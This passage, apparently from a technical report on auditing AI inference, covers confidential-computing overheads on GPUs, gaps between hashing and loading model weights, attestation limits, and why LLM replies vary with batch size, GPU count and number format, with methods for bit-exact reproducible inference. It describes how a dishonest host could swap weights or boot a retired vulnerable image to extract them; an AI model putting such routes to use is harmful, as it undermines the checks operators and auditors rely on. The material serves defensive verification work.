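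Asad and Grunseid put the single-GPU overhead with the patched engine at under 1%. They base that figure on one series of tests on a 72-billion-weight model, varying only the number of simultaneous requests. Llama 3.1 8B has much shorter steps, so the same fixed delay would take up a larger share of each. If an operator ran this smaller model on an unpatched engine and lost 39% of its throughput, they would need about 64% more GPUs to serve the same traffic.

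With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink causes a further slowdown. Asad and Grunseid put the loss of speed in joint operations at about 10%, although the speeds they list work out at 13% to 16%. The effect on a workload depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices of each layer across GPUs, which must then combine their partial results in every layer. Most of the exchange that causes the slowdown happens during prefill, so services with long prompts and short replies slow down the most. With MiniMax-M2.7's attention layers split this way, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. For Qwen3.5-397B, whose attention layers were not split, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The comparison is rough because the models and GPU counts differ, but the opposite trends fit this explanation.

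GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every training step. The paper's summary reports a training overhead of 10% to 13%, but that range leaves out the FP8 run, which had an overhead of 24%.

Loading the weights is slower as well. Transfers to the GPU reached 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. At these speeds, the example model's 16 GB would take 1.6 to 4.6 seconds to transfer instead of 0.3. This hardly matters if reading the weights from storage takes eight seconds anyway. The benchmark did not include the time for attestation or starting the virtual machine.

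NVIDIA also disables kernel profiling and fine-grained GPU timers in confidential mode, because they could leak information about protected data. Some engines use those timers to pick the fastest kernel, and Asad and Grunseid found that the readings become unusable. The same server might therefore select different kernels with the mode on, and different kernels may round differently, so the specification should record the mode.

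### Between checking the weights and using them

A hash check verifies only the copy of the weights that the hashing program read. Usually a program on the CPU hashes the file and compares the result with the expected value, and the server then loads the weights into the GPU. Somebody who alters the file or the copy in memory after the check but before the load can make the server load different weights undetected. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

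*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes to close the gap between checking the weights and loading them by hashing the weights on the GPU that will use them. However, the paper's sample code leaves the gap open. It reads the file from disk to hash it on a GPU, then reads it from disk again to load the model. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads would still go undetected. To prevent this, the hash has to cover the bytes already in GPU memory.

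*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a tool that does this. An ordinary hash such as SHA-256 processes a file in sequence because each step needs the previous result, so it cannot use the thousands of arithmetic units on a GPU. The tool instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks in parallel. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats the pairing until a single value remains, the root of a Merkle tree. The example model's 16 GB would make about two million blocks and need 21 rounds of pairing. The fastest version reads each layer where it already is in memory. A simpler version first copies the layers into one place, which would need another 16 GB.

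On one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, the fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The speedup was smallest with SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, and largest with SHA-3 on GPT2-XL, the biggest model tested. Hashing GPT2-XL on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm. GPT2-XL has only 1.6 billion weights, so these ratios may not carry over to a model spread across many GPUs.

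Spoczynski and Melara expect GPU hashing to cut the time to hash a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Their estimates of CPU speed are inconsistent. They give several minutes for 100 GB, but also 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. At the second speed, a CPU would hash Llama 3.1 8B in 6 to 12 seconds. An operator who loads the model once a day can easily accept that delay. GPU hashing is more useful for repeated checks on a running server, or where weights go from storage to GPU memory without passing through the CPU.

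An operator who adopts a hash tree needs new expected values, because the root of the tree differs from the ordinary hash of the same file. A server may also merge, convert or split weights as it loads them, which changes the bytes in memory. The safest way to get the expected root is probably to load the correct weights on a trusted machine with identical settings and hash them there.

None of this would convince an outsider who distrusts the operator. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running the check can be trusted. A dishonest provider could hash the right weights and then serve different ones, or report the expected hash without computing it. Spoczynski and Melara want TDX to attest the check, but they say this is impossible on current hardware and are waiting for TDX Connect, which extends TDX to devices such as GPUs.

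NVIDIA's existing confidential mode seems to allow a simpler solution. The attested loader reads the encrypted file once into protected memory, hashes the decrypted copy and sends that same copy to the GPU over the encrypted link. The host then cannot swap the weights unless it exploits a flaw in the attested software or the hardware.

### What a valid report leaves open

A launch report describes the software at the moment of measurement. If a malicious request exploits a bug in vLLM an hour later, the register keeps its value and a new report still passes. The measurement also leaves out settings that arrive with each request, such as the temperature. Only checks during execution can catch such an exploit or an unexpected change in these settings.

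An auditor can match a hash against its expected value to confirm that the server is running a particular vLLM image, but the match doesn't show what that image does. To learn that, the auditor has to read the source code and confirm that it produces exactly this image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which one party publishes the image and the others rebuild it from the source and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, including compilation, the container image and the final packaging, because one embedded timestamp or a newer version of a library is enough to change the hash. Where a reproducible build is not feasible, the auditor can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or rely on an image that a third party has built and others have examined.

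An authentic image can also be unsafe. Suppose the operator retires a version of the server because of a security flaw. An attacker who controls the host can start that old version, pass attestation with its genuine hash, receive the key and use the flaw to extract the weights. The operator therefore has to remove a version's hash from the key service's list as soon as that version is retired.

This proof depends on trusting the chip makers, because anyone who obtained a maker's signing keys could forge reports for any software. Outsiders can check very little of the design. Gu and colleagues tried to establish which processor on the GPU produces its report, but NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents, and the firmware that would settle the question is closed. They see no security difference between the two, since both are inside the trusted area, but an auditor still has to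 trust NVIDIA about what happens there. Researchers have also found several flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP, which the makers correct through firmware and microcode updates. A verifier should reject reports from versions that lack the fixes.

Researchers have also published physical attacks on this kind of hardware. NVIDIA's threat model excludes the sophisticated ones, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This offers some reassurance to a commercial cloud customer, but much less to a state that must rely on hardware in a rival's data centre.

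## Why the same request can give different results

An auditor can re-run a logged request with the same software and weights and still get different text. This happens even at temperature zero (greedy decoding), where the server makes no random draw. The differences come from rounding and from anything that changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point addition is non-associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, and 0.1 is too small to change any stored digit of 1e20 (a 1 followed by 20 zeros), so the first calculation loses the 0.1 to rounding before the subtraction. The second calculation keeps it because the large numbers cancel first. In Thinking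 Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The effect is larger in bf16, which has so few digits that neighbouring values just above 1.0 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. If the two small numbers come first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1.0 comes earlier, each small number is added separately and rounded away, so the total stays at 1.0. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

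GPU kernels usually keep their running totals in 32 bits, which makes the differences much smaller. But they round each result to 16 bits when they store it for the next operation, and a tiny difference in the total can change which way it rounds. A forward pass contains many such sums, each with thousands of terms that the GPU may divide among its cores.

### Thread timing or server load

People often attribute varying replies to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish. That order affects atomic additions, where several cores add to the same place in memory as each one finishes, so the same program can give different totals on the same data.

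Thinking Machines argues that thread timing is not the main cause of differing results in inference, because a language model's forward pass normally contains no atomic additions. To show that parallel work can be repeatable, Horace He multiplied two random 2,048 × 2,048 bf16 matrices, then repeated this 1,000 times. Every result matched the first to the last bit.

In a second test, He multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplied only the first row by that same matrix. The first row of the answer should be identical in both cases, but some entries differed by as much as 1,669.25. The difference is this large mainly because the inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000. Running totals in this sum can reach about a billion, and the difference is less than two millionths of that. The test proves that the number of rows can change a result, but it doesn't give a good estimate of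 how much logits shift in a real model.

The number of rows matters because the software library selects a kernel according to the shape of the matrices. Suppose a kernel divides an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers into tiles of 128 by 128 and gives each tile to one core. That makes 64 tiles, so an H100 with 114 cores would leave 50 of them idle. To use them, the library can split each sum among several cores and add the partial totals at the end, a method called split-K. With more rows, there are enough tiles to keep the cores busy, and one core can do each sum from start to finish. The two methods add the numbers in a different order, so the rounding differs.

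During decode, each request contributes one row, so the number of rows is the batch size, which changes constantly on a busy server. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same requests in the same batches, but customers can't see or control the other requests in their batch. Horace He concludes that varying load is the primary reason nearly all inference services give different replies to the same request.

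To measure the effect, He asked Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. There were 80 distinct replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When He switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

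The experiment covers only one prompt and one model. Replacing the kernels would also have removed any atomic additions, so the experiment alone doesn't rule out thread timing as the cause. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) provides a better control by leaving the kernels of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library unmodified. Repeated runs gave bitwise identical results when the GPU model, software, quantization, number of GPUs and batch size were fixed. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the first request's results, but changing the text of those other requests never did.

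Cankaya also found that batch size does not always matter. During decode, batches of four and five sometimes gave the same result, but less often as the sequence grew. During prefill, matches became more common with length, and above about 4,000 tokens batch size made no difference. An operator who tests only the prefill of long prompts could wrongly conclude that a server is batch-invariant.

Thread timing does affect the results of some quantized models. Cankaya ran Qwen3 8B with weights in GPTQ, a quantized format. The model gave identical results each time with vLLM's Marlin kernel, but not with the ExLlama kernel that vLLM used when Marlin was off. The ExLlama code contains atomic additions. Training is more susceptible to thread timing because some kernels for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, also use atomic additions.

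The KV cache can have a similar effect to batch size. He gives the example of an attention kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32. A 128-token prompt needs four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles them separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, which changes how the sums are grouped. A reply can therefore depend on whether somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

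### Number of GPUs, hardware and software

Tensor parallelism splits a model's matrices across GPUs. In some splits, each GPU computes complete sums for its own share of the output, so the order of addition does not change. In others, each GPU adds up only part of every sum, and the GPUs then combine their partial totals. With these splits, going from two GPUs to four changes the order of addition, because it changes how many partial totals there are and which terms each contains. Pipeline parallelism avoids this problem by putting whole layers on different GPUs. In Cankaya's test, Mistral Small 3 gave the same results on one, two and four GPUs.

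In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on competition problems with a fixed seed, using one, two, four and eight GPUs and three batch sizes. The 12 configurations produced an average of 9.6 distinct replies per problem, or 7.2 with batch-invariant kernels. Those kernels made replies independent of batch size on one or two GPUs, but not on four or eight, probably because the order of addition can change the sum of four or more partial totals but not of two. According to *CoRun* (2026), a proposal for repeatable inference, the order can even depend on a request's position in the batch when GPUs pass partial totals around a ring, a common way to combine them.

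The GPU model matters because its tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, add and round in a way fixed by the chip. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's V100 and A100 tensor cores accumulate sums differently, while the L40S's behave like the A100's. An L40S and an A100 may still give different results if the library selects different kernels for them. Separate cards of the same model should agree. Cankaya got identical results from A100s at two hosting companies, although one used PCIe cards and the other SXM cards.

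Software updates are less predictable. On A100s, moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPUs, changed nothing in Cankaya's tests, but between versions 11.8 and 12.1 the model's intermediate values shifted by 1% to 5%. Changing just one component can alter a model's replies. In the self-published book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports that switching between two implementations of attention, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, changed 39% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to 256 maths questions. For Qwen3-8B the figure was 52% to 55%, while reruns with the same implementation differed in under 1% of cases.

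A specification must also name the exact number format. FP16 and bf16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) found that switching from one to the other on the same hardware changed the replies to between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router in each expert layer scores the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied at the cut-off, a rounding difference can swap one for the other. The token then passes through different weights, so a tiny numerical change becomes a large one.

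*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) compared which experts the routers selected in a training engine and in an inference engine, given the same text. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Two runs of the same inference engine should differ much less, because they share most of their code.

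Direct evidence that mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to batch size than dense models is weak. Verma sent one prompt in five batch arrangements and at first got four distinct replies from a mixture-of-experts model and two from a dense one. In repeated tests, the mixture-of-experts model gave two distinct replies and the dense model gave one, but another dense model also gave two. Routing alone does not make results unrepeatable. In Cankaya's tests, three mixture-of-experts models gave identical results on repeated runs with contexts of about 120,000 tokens.

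### How one token changes the rest of the reply

Most rounding differences don't change the text, because the most likely token is usually well ahead of the next. Yuan and colleagues give an example where the lead was small. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. These probabilities imply that the gap between the two logits shrank from about 0.125 to almost nothing. Neighbouring bf16 values between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit could account for the switch.

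Once the runs choose different tokens, every later step starts from different text, so the logits differ by far more than rounding alone would cause.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this with Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests per second, and compared the replies over 512 tokens. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some replies matched all the way through. Between the first and second differences, most replies had almost no matching tokens. Comparing tokens by position somewhat exaggerates the change in meaning, because one extra word shifts everything after it and sentences with the same meaning no longer line up. Still, the results show that the number of differing tokens is a poor measure of how far a computation departed from its specification, since a single near-tie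 can change hundreds of tokens.

### What happens to benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, using two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought before it answers. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems and MATH500 has 500 problems. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points. The last three columns show the share of problems for which the configurations did not all produce the same reply.

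| Model and benchmark | Spread, bf16 | Spread, FP16 | Spread, FP32 | Replies differ, bf16 | Replies differ, FP16 | Replies differ, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 53.3% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 77.6% | 36.0% | 9.2% |

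The paper's summary understates the largest figure by describing it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 configurations means the best and worst scores were at least six problems apart. AIME'24 has so few problems that each is worth 3.3 points, which is why the spread on MATH500 is much narrower. The reasoning model's replies also had more chances to diverge because they could run to 32,768 tokens. On AIME'24 with bf16, the length of its replies to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

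Benchmark scores can stay stable even when many replies change. On MATH500 with bf16, the reasoning model's replies differed on almost every problem, but its accuracy had a spread of only about one point. An auditor who compares only benchmark scores may therefore miss changes that comparing logits would reveal. FP32 made differences much rarer but did not eliminate them, and it took about twice the memory and time. According to the paper's text, 2.2% of the reasoning model's MATH500 replies differed in FP32, but its detailed results show the 5.8% cited above.

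The experiment doesn't show which setting matters most. Smaller batches usually made the leading token's probability vary more. Using four GPUs instead of two increased the variation on L40S cards but often reduced it on A100s. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to thread scheduling, but their tests vary only the configuration, so the results fit He's explanation equally well.

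### Finding the cause in a given system

An operator who sees different replies should first compare logits or token probabilities, because two runs can differ numerically and still produce the same text. Both runs should process the same fixed sequence of tokens, so that one early difference does not invalidate the rest of the comparison. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work.

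1. Compare the two configurations with the specification, especially the quantization, number format and attention implementation. In Cankaya's rough ranking, these cause the largest numerical differences, ahead of the GPU model, batch size and tensor parallelism.
2. Send the request twice to an otherwise idle server, with reuse of the KV cache between requests switched off. If the results differ, look for atomic additions, particularly in the kernels for quantized weights. Then try another card of the same model with the same software. If only the first card gives varying results, it may be faulty.
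3. Repeat the request alongside 1, 3, 7 and 31 others, with both short and long prompts, and examine prefill and decode separately. Differences here point to kernels that depend on batch size.
4. Run the request alone again, once with an empty cache and once after a request with the same beginning. A difference means that cache reuse changes the order of addition.
5. Keep the batch the same and change the number of GPUs.
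6. Change one software component at a time, and only then the GPU model.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the operator should also log which experts processed each token. If the first large jump in the intermediate values coincides with a change of expert, routing has amplified a smaller difference, and the operator still has to find where that difference began.

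## Making the model's computation reproducible

The second run must add the same numbers in the same order as the first to reproduce a result to the last bit. An operator can use kernels that keep the same order however busy the server is, or arrange the work so that ordinary kernels always receive batches of the same shape. Both methods slow the server down. Alternatively, the server can run at full speed and log enough detail for an auditor to recreate the order later, but the auditor then has to do the extra work.

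Each route covers only certain changes, and none of them makes an A100 agree with an H100.

### Kernels with one order of addition

Most operations in a forward pass process each number separately, so batch size normally doesn't affect them. Thinking Machines names three operations that add numbers together and therefore need batch-invariant kernels: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

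**RMSNorm** rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the sum of their squares. The simplest invariant kernel gives each token to one core, which adds its squares from start to finish. If there are more tokens than cores, each core takes several tokens in turn, and the order within each sum stays the same. If there are fewer, the invariant kernel leaves the extra cores idle, whereas an ordinary kernel would split the sums among them. Leaving cores idle is usually tolerable because a small batch finishes quickly.

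**Matrix multiplication** works in a similar way, with one core computing every sum in its tile, without split-K. But the GPU's matrix instructions come in several sizes, and each may add its terms in a different order. Libraries normally pick a smaller instruction for a small batch, and for a single request the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores at all. The easiest solution is to compile one configuration and use it for every batch size, although this wastes most of a large instruction when the batch is small.

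**Attention** is the hardest of the three. For each new token, it computes a weighted sum of values stored for all earlier tokens. During decode, a request contributes one new token at a time but may have thousands of earlier ones. Computing the whole sum on a single core would be slow for a long context and leave most of the GPU idle, so the kernel has to split the sum into pieces.

Ordinary kernels split the context into as many equal pieces as will keep the cores busy. That number depends on the batch, so the boundaries move when other requests arrive. Always using four pieces would not solve the problem, because the context length also varies. Suppose the server computes token 1,000 by itself during decode. The four pieces end at tokens 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. If the server instead processes that token in a prefill chunk that runs to token 1,200, the pieces end at 300, 600, 900 and 1,200.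 Tokens after 1,000 don't contribute to its result, but the terms that do are now grouped differently.

If each piece has a fixed size of 256 tokens, the boundaries are at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases, and the fourth piece has the remaining 232 tokens. A longer context has more pieces, but the earlier ones stay the same. The engine must also write new tokens into the KV cache before attention begins, so that the kernel reads cached and new tokens as one continuous sequence.

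Attention of this kind gives the same result in prefill and decode. An auditor who has the finished reply can therefore compute the logits for every position in a single prefill pass over the whole text. If prefill and decode give different results, an exact check has to repeat the decode one token at a time.

In vLLM, an operator turns on batch-invariant kernels by setting the variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. As of November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It supports these chips:

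- NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher, which means the A100 and later generations
- AMD Instinct GPUs with the architecture codes gfx90a, gfx942 and gfx950
- Intel GPUs that support Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels

The tested models include the Llama 3.1 series and several mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3. With tensor parallelism, vLLM combines the GPUs' partial sums in a fixed order. This makes a reply independent of the batch for a given number of GPUs, but the reply may still differ between two GPUs and four.

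### Equal results on different numbers of GPUs

The number of GPUs matters only in layers where each GPU holds part of every sum. In a typical transformer, these are the last matrix multiplication in the attention block and the last one in the feed-forward block. Zhang and colleagues wrote Tree-Based Invariant Kernels (TBIK) for these layers. The kernels divide each sum into a fixed number of tiles and add the tiles' totals in pairs, then the pairs in pairs. With eight tiles, the order is:

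((t₁ + t₂) + (t₃ + t₄)) + ((t₅ + t₆) + (t₇ + t₈))

A single GPU does all seven additions. With two GPUs, each computes half of the expression, and they add the two results at the end. With four, each starts by adding one pair. Every addition has the same two inputs in all three cases, so it rounds the same way. This requires a number of GPUs that fits the tree, such as one, two, four or eight.

Zhang and colleagues added these kernels to the batch-invariant ones and repeated their test with 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size. Llama 3.1 8B now gave the same reply to each problem in every combination, compared with an average of 7.2 different replies per problem with batch-invariant kernels alone. The predicted probabilities were also identical. With these kernels on both machines, an auditor could check a four-GPU server on a single GPU of the same type, if the model fits in that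 GPU's memory. The kernels don't yet support quantized formats.

### Fixed shapes with ordinary kernels

Writing special kernels takes a lot of work, much of which has to be repeated for new chips and models. Two systems avoid most of this work by relying on a weaker property called position invariance. A kernel is position-invariant if a request gets the same result in any slot of the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Most ordinary kernels already have this property.

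LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, lets the server decode in ordinary batches and then checks the tokens in a separate pass of fixed size. Suppose that pass covers four tokens, prefill has produced token 0, and the server has decoded tokens 1 to 3. The checking pass runs tokens 0 to 3 through the model together and computes its own versions of tokens 1 to 4. If tokens 1 to 3 match, the server keeps them and adds token 4. If token 2 is the first mismatch, the server keeps token 1 and the checking pass's version of token 2, discards token 3 and resumes decoding. Every check therefore adds at least one token to the reply.

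The user receives tokens only after the check. The server replaces the tokens' KV cache entries with those from the checking pass, because small differences left in the cache could change a later token. Prefill needs no check, since the server avoids mixing the prompt with arbitrary other prompts.

A larger checking pass uses the GPU more efficiently, but the server must discard more work after a mismatch. With Llama 3.1 8B, the server had to recompute 6.81% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.41% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests in one pass, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

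LLM-42's check removes only rounding differences. It uses the server's own weights and software, so output from the wrong model would pass. LLM-42 also adds numbers in different orders during prefill and decode, so the server can't reuse cached results between requests or between turns of a conversation.

*CoRun* fixes the shapes in advance, so no token needs a second check. The server prefills each prompt by itself, at its natural length. It then decodes in a batch that always has 256 slots, filling unused ones with dummy tokens, so requests can arrive and finish without changing the shape. The server also does not split attention sums during decode, because where the splits fall could depend on the lengths of other requests. If it uses several GPUs, it adds their partial totals in a fixed tree.

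The paper tests repeatability on 32 prompts for each of three large models, first alone and then in a batch of 32. All tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. The replies had at most eight tokens, and runs often produce the same text for hundreds of tokens before they diverge, so comparing exact probabilities makes the test much more sensitive than comparing text alone. For longer replies, the paper relies on a proof that if two runs match at one step, they also match at the next, provided that the kernels have the properties the paper lists.

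An auditor who re-runs one of *CoRun*'s replies also has to decode in 256 slots. This is wasteful if the auditor checks only one reply, but they can use the other slots to check more replies.

### Recording the conditions and replaying them

Cankaya leaves the server's kernels as they are. If none of them uses atomic additions, the order of addition follows entirely from conditions that the operator can write down:

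- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the quantized format that the server uses
- the parallelism, separately for prefill and decode
- the versions of all relevant software, including the attention implementation and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every forward pass

Only the last item normally changes while the server is running. Recording it takes one integer per decode step, so a 512-token reply needs 512 integers, or about 1 KB at two bytes each. If a pass mixes prefill and decode, the log must also contain each request's phase and length.

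It seems safer to record the lengths for every pass. *CoRun* turns off split attention because other requests' lengths can change how the kernel divides a sum, even when all the requests are decoding. With 256 requests and four bytes per length, recording the lengths adds 1 KB per step, or only four bytes for each of the 256 tokens produced.

The auditor then rebuilds a batch of the same shape around the logged request. In Cankaya's tests, the text of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, so the auditor can probably use dummy text without seeing other customers' prompts. An operator should test dummy text before relying on it for a mixture-of-experts model, because the text of the other requests determines how many tokens each expert receives, which may change the shape of the expert's calculation.

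Replay normally requires the same GPU model, but Cankaya also built an emulator that reproduces GPU rounding on a CPU. It copies how the tensor cores add. An A100, for example, adds eight products at a time to a running total and drops any bits outside a 26-bit window. For functions such as exponentials, the emulator looks up the GPU's results in tables, one of which takes up 4 GB. It also needs a list of which kernel NVIDIA's cuBLAS library uses for each matrix shape.

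For Qwen3-4B, the emulator matched every value in the feed-forward block on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. It also matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in an attention block with 4,000 tokens. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or some proprietary kernels that GPUs of the H100's generation use for short sequences.

Emulation is slow but may be practical for a small sample. Cankaya considers an auditor who checks 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, and emulation overhead would multiply that by at least ten.

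Replay can expose work that the provider did not report. If a provider secretly adds another job to a batch, rounding may change, and the results may no longer match a replay at the recorded batch size. Batch-invariant kernels would hide the extra job. Ordinary kernels don't always expose it either, because batch size stops affecting the prefill of long prompts.

The method fails when a kernel uses atomic additions, because no log records which core finished first. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has 4-bit weights, was the only mixture-of-experts model in Cankaya's tests that gave varying results for this reason. An operator should therefore find and replace such kernels before relying on replay.

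### What reproducibility costs

Recording and replaying adds almost no overhead for the server. The table gives the measured overhead of the other methods. TFLOPS means trillions of floating-point operations per second.

| Source and route | Set-up | Normal | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, batch-invariant vLLM | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 replies of 90 to 110 tokens | 26 s | 42 s |
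| Gond and colleagues, one batch-invariant matrix multiplication | Matrix sizes from Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | 527 TFLOPS | 194 TFLOPS |
| Gond and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode | Llama 3.1 8B, 11 requests, one of which needs repeatable output | 931 tokens/s | 415 tokens/s |
| Gond and colleagues, LLM-42 | The same 11 requests | 931 tokens/s | 911 tokens/s |
| Zhang and colleagues, TBIK with batch-invariant kernels | Qwen3-8B on four H20s, batch of 64 | Baseline | 22–63% more time |
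| *CoRun*, batch-invariant vLLM | Qwen3-235B, 300 requests modelled on real traffic | 37 s | 124 s |
| *CoRun*, batch-invariant vLLM | One decode step, 32 requests of varying length | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |
| *CoRun*, its own method | The same decode step | 19.4 ms | 32.6 ms |

These figures cannot be compared directly because they come from different models, GPUs and software versions, and some cover only a single operation or decode step. The 42-second run in the first row used an improved attention kernel. The run took 55 seconds without it.

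The slowdown from making matrix multiplication reproducible depends heavily on the test set-up. Thinking Machines reported a performance loss of about 20% for its kernels, while Gond and colleagues measured 63% with kernels from the same source. The matrix shapes probably explain part of the gap. In *CoRun*'s tests, the slowdown grew with the length of each sum and reached a factor of 36.

Gond and colleagues report a 56% loss in the 11-request test. The loss is so large because one request forces the other ten onto the slower kernels. When they gave SGLang 4,096 requests at once, its deterministic mode lost 24% to 36%. An operator with only a few requests that need repeatable output could send them to a separate server, although Gond and colleagues point out that smaller batches would use the GPUs less efficiently.

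Part of the slowdown comes from immature code. Zhang and colleagues did not optimise their kernels and think they could be made faster. Cankaya cites a technical report in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels in its V4 models. This is the developer's own claim, but it suggests that reproducibility is possible with smaller losses than those in the table.

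In the most recent comparison of its kind, *CoRun* achieved 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode across three large models and six workloads. The gains were smallest on the traffic-based workload, where one long reply at the end ran almost alone in a batch of 256. In a separate test with a single active request, *CoRun* was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 slots. Prefilling prompts one at a time also means that a short prompt may have to wait behind a long one.

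The evidence conflicts on LLM-42's speed when every request needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads and 6% slower in the eighth. In *CoRun*'s test, LLM-42 was slower than both *CoRun* and batch-invariant kernels. That test checked 64 tokens at a time, so with 256 active requests, an average of four requests became due for checking at every decode step.

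*CoRun* also reports far more discarded work than Gond and colleagues do. In *CoRun*'s tests, LLM-42 threw away 18% of the tokens it decoded with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Gond and colleagues recomputed at most 11% in their offline runs, all with Llama 3.1 8B. When all requests are available from the start, as in those runs, the batch size varies less, so mismatches are rare. Each paper compares its own system with a rival, so an operator should repeat the comparison with the traffic the server will receive.

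### Testing and proving that the results match

A server can still produce mismatched logits in a mode that its developers call batch-invariant or deterministic. In September 2026, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared complete sets of logits from vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on one H200. They changed four things that should not affect a reply:

- the size and order of the batch
- the size of the chunks into which the server divides a long prompt during prefill
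- whether the server computes a token's logits in decode or in prefill
- whether the server reuses earlier results from the KV cache

The table shows how many pairs matched to the last bit. FA3 (FlashAttention 3) and Triton are alternative attention kernels.

| Engine and mode | Model | Batch, of 296 | Chunks, of 90 | Prefill and decode, of 384 | Cache reuse, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
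| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 or Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
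| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

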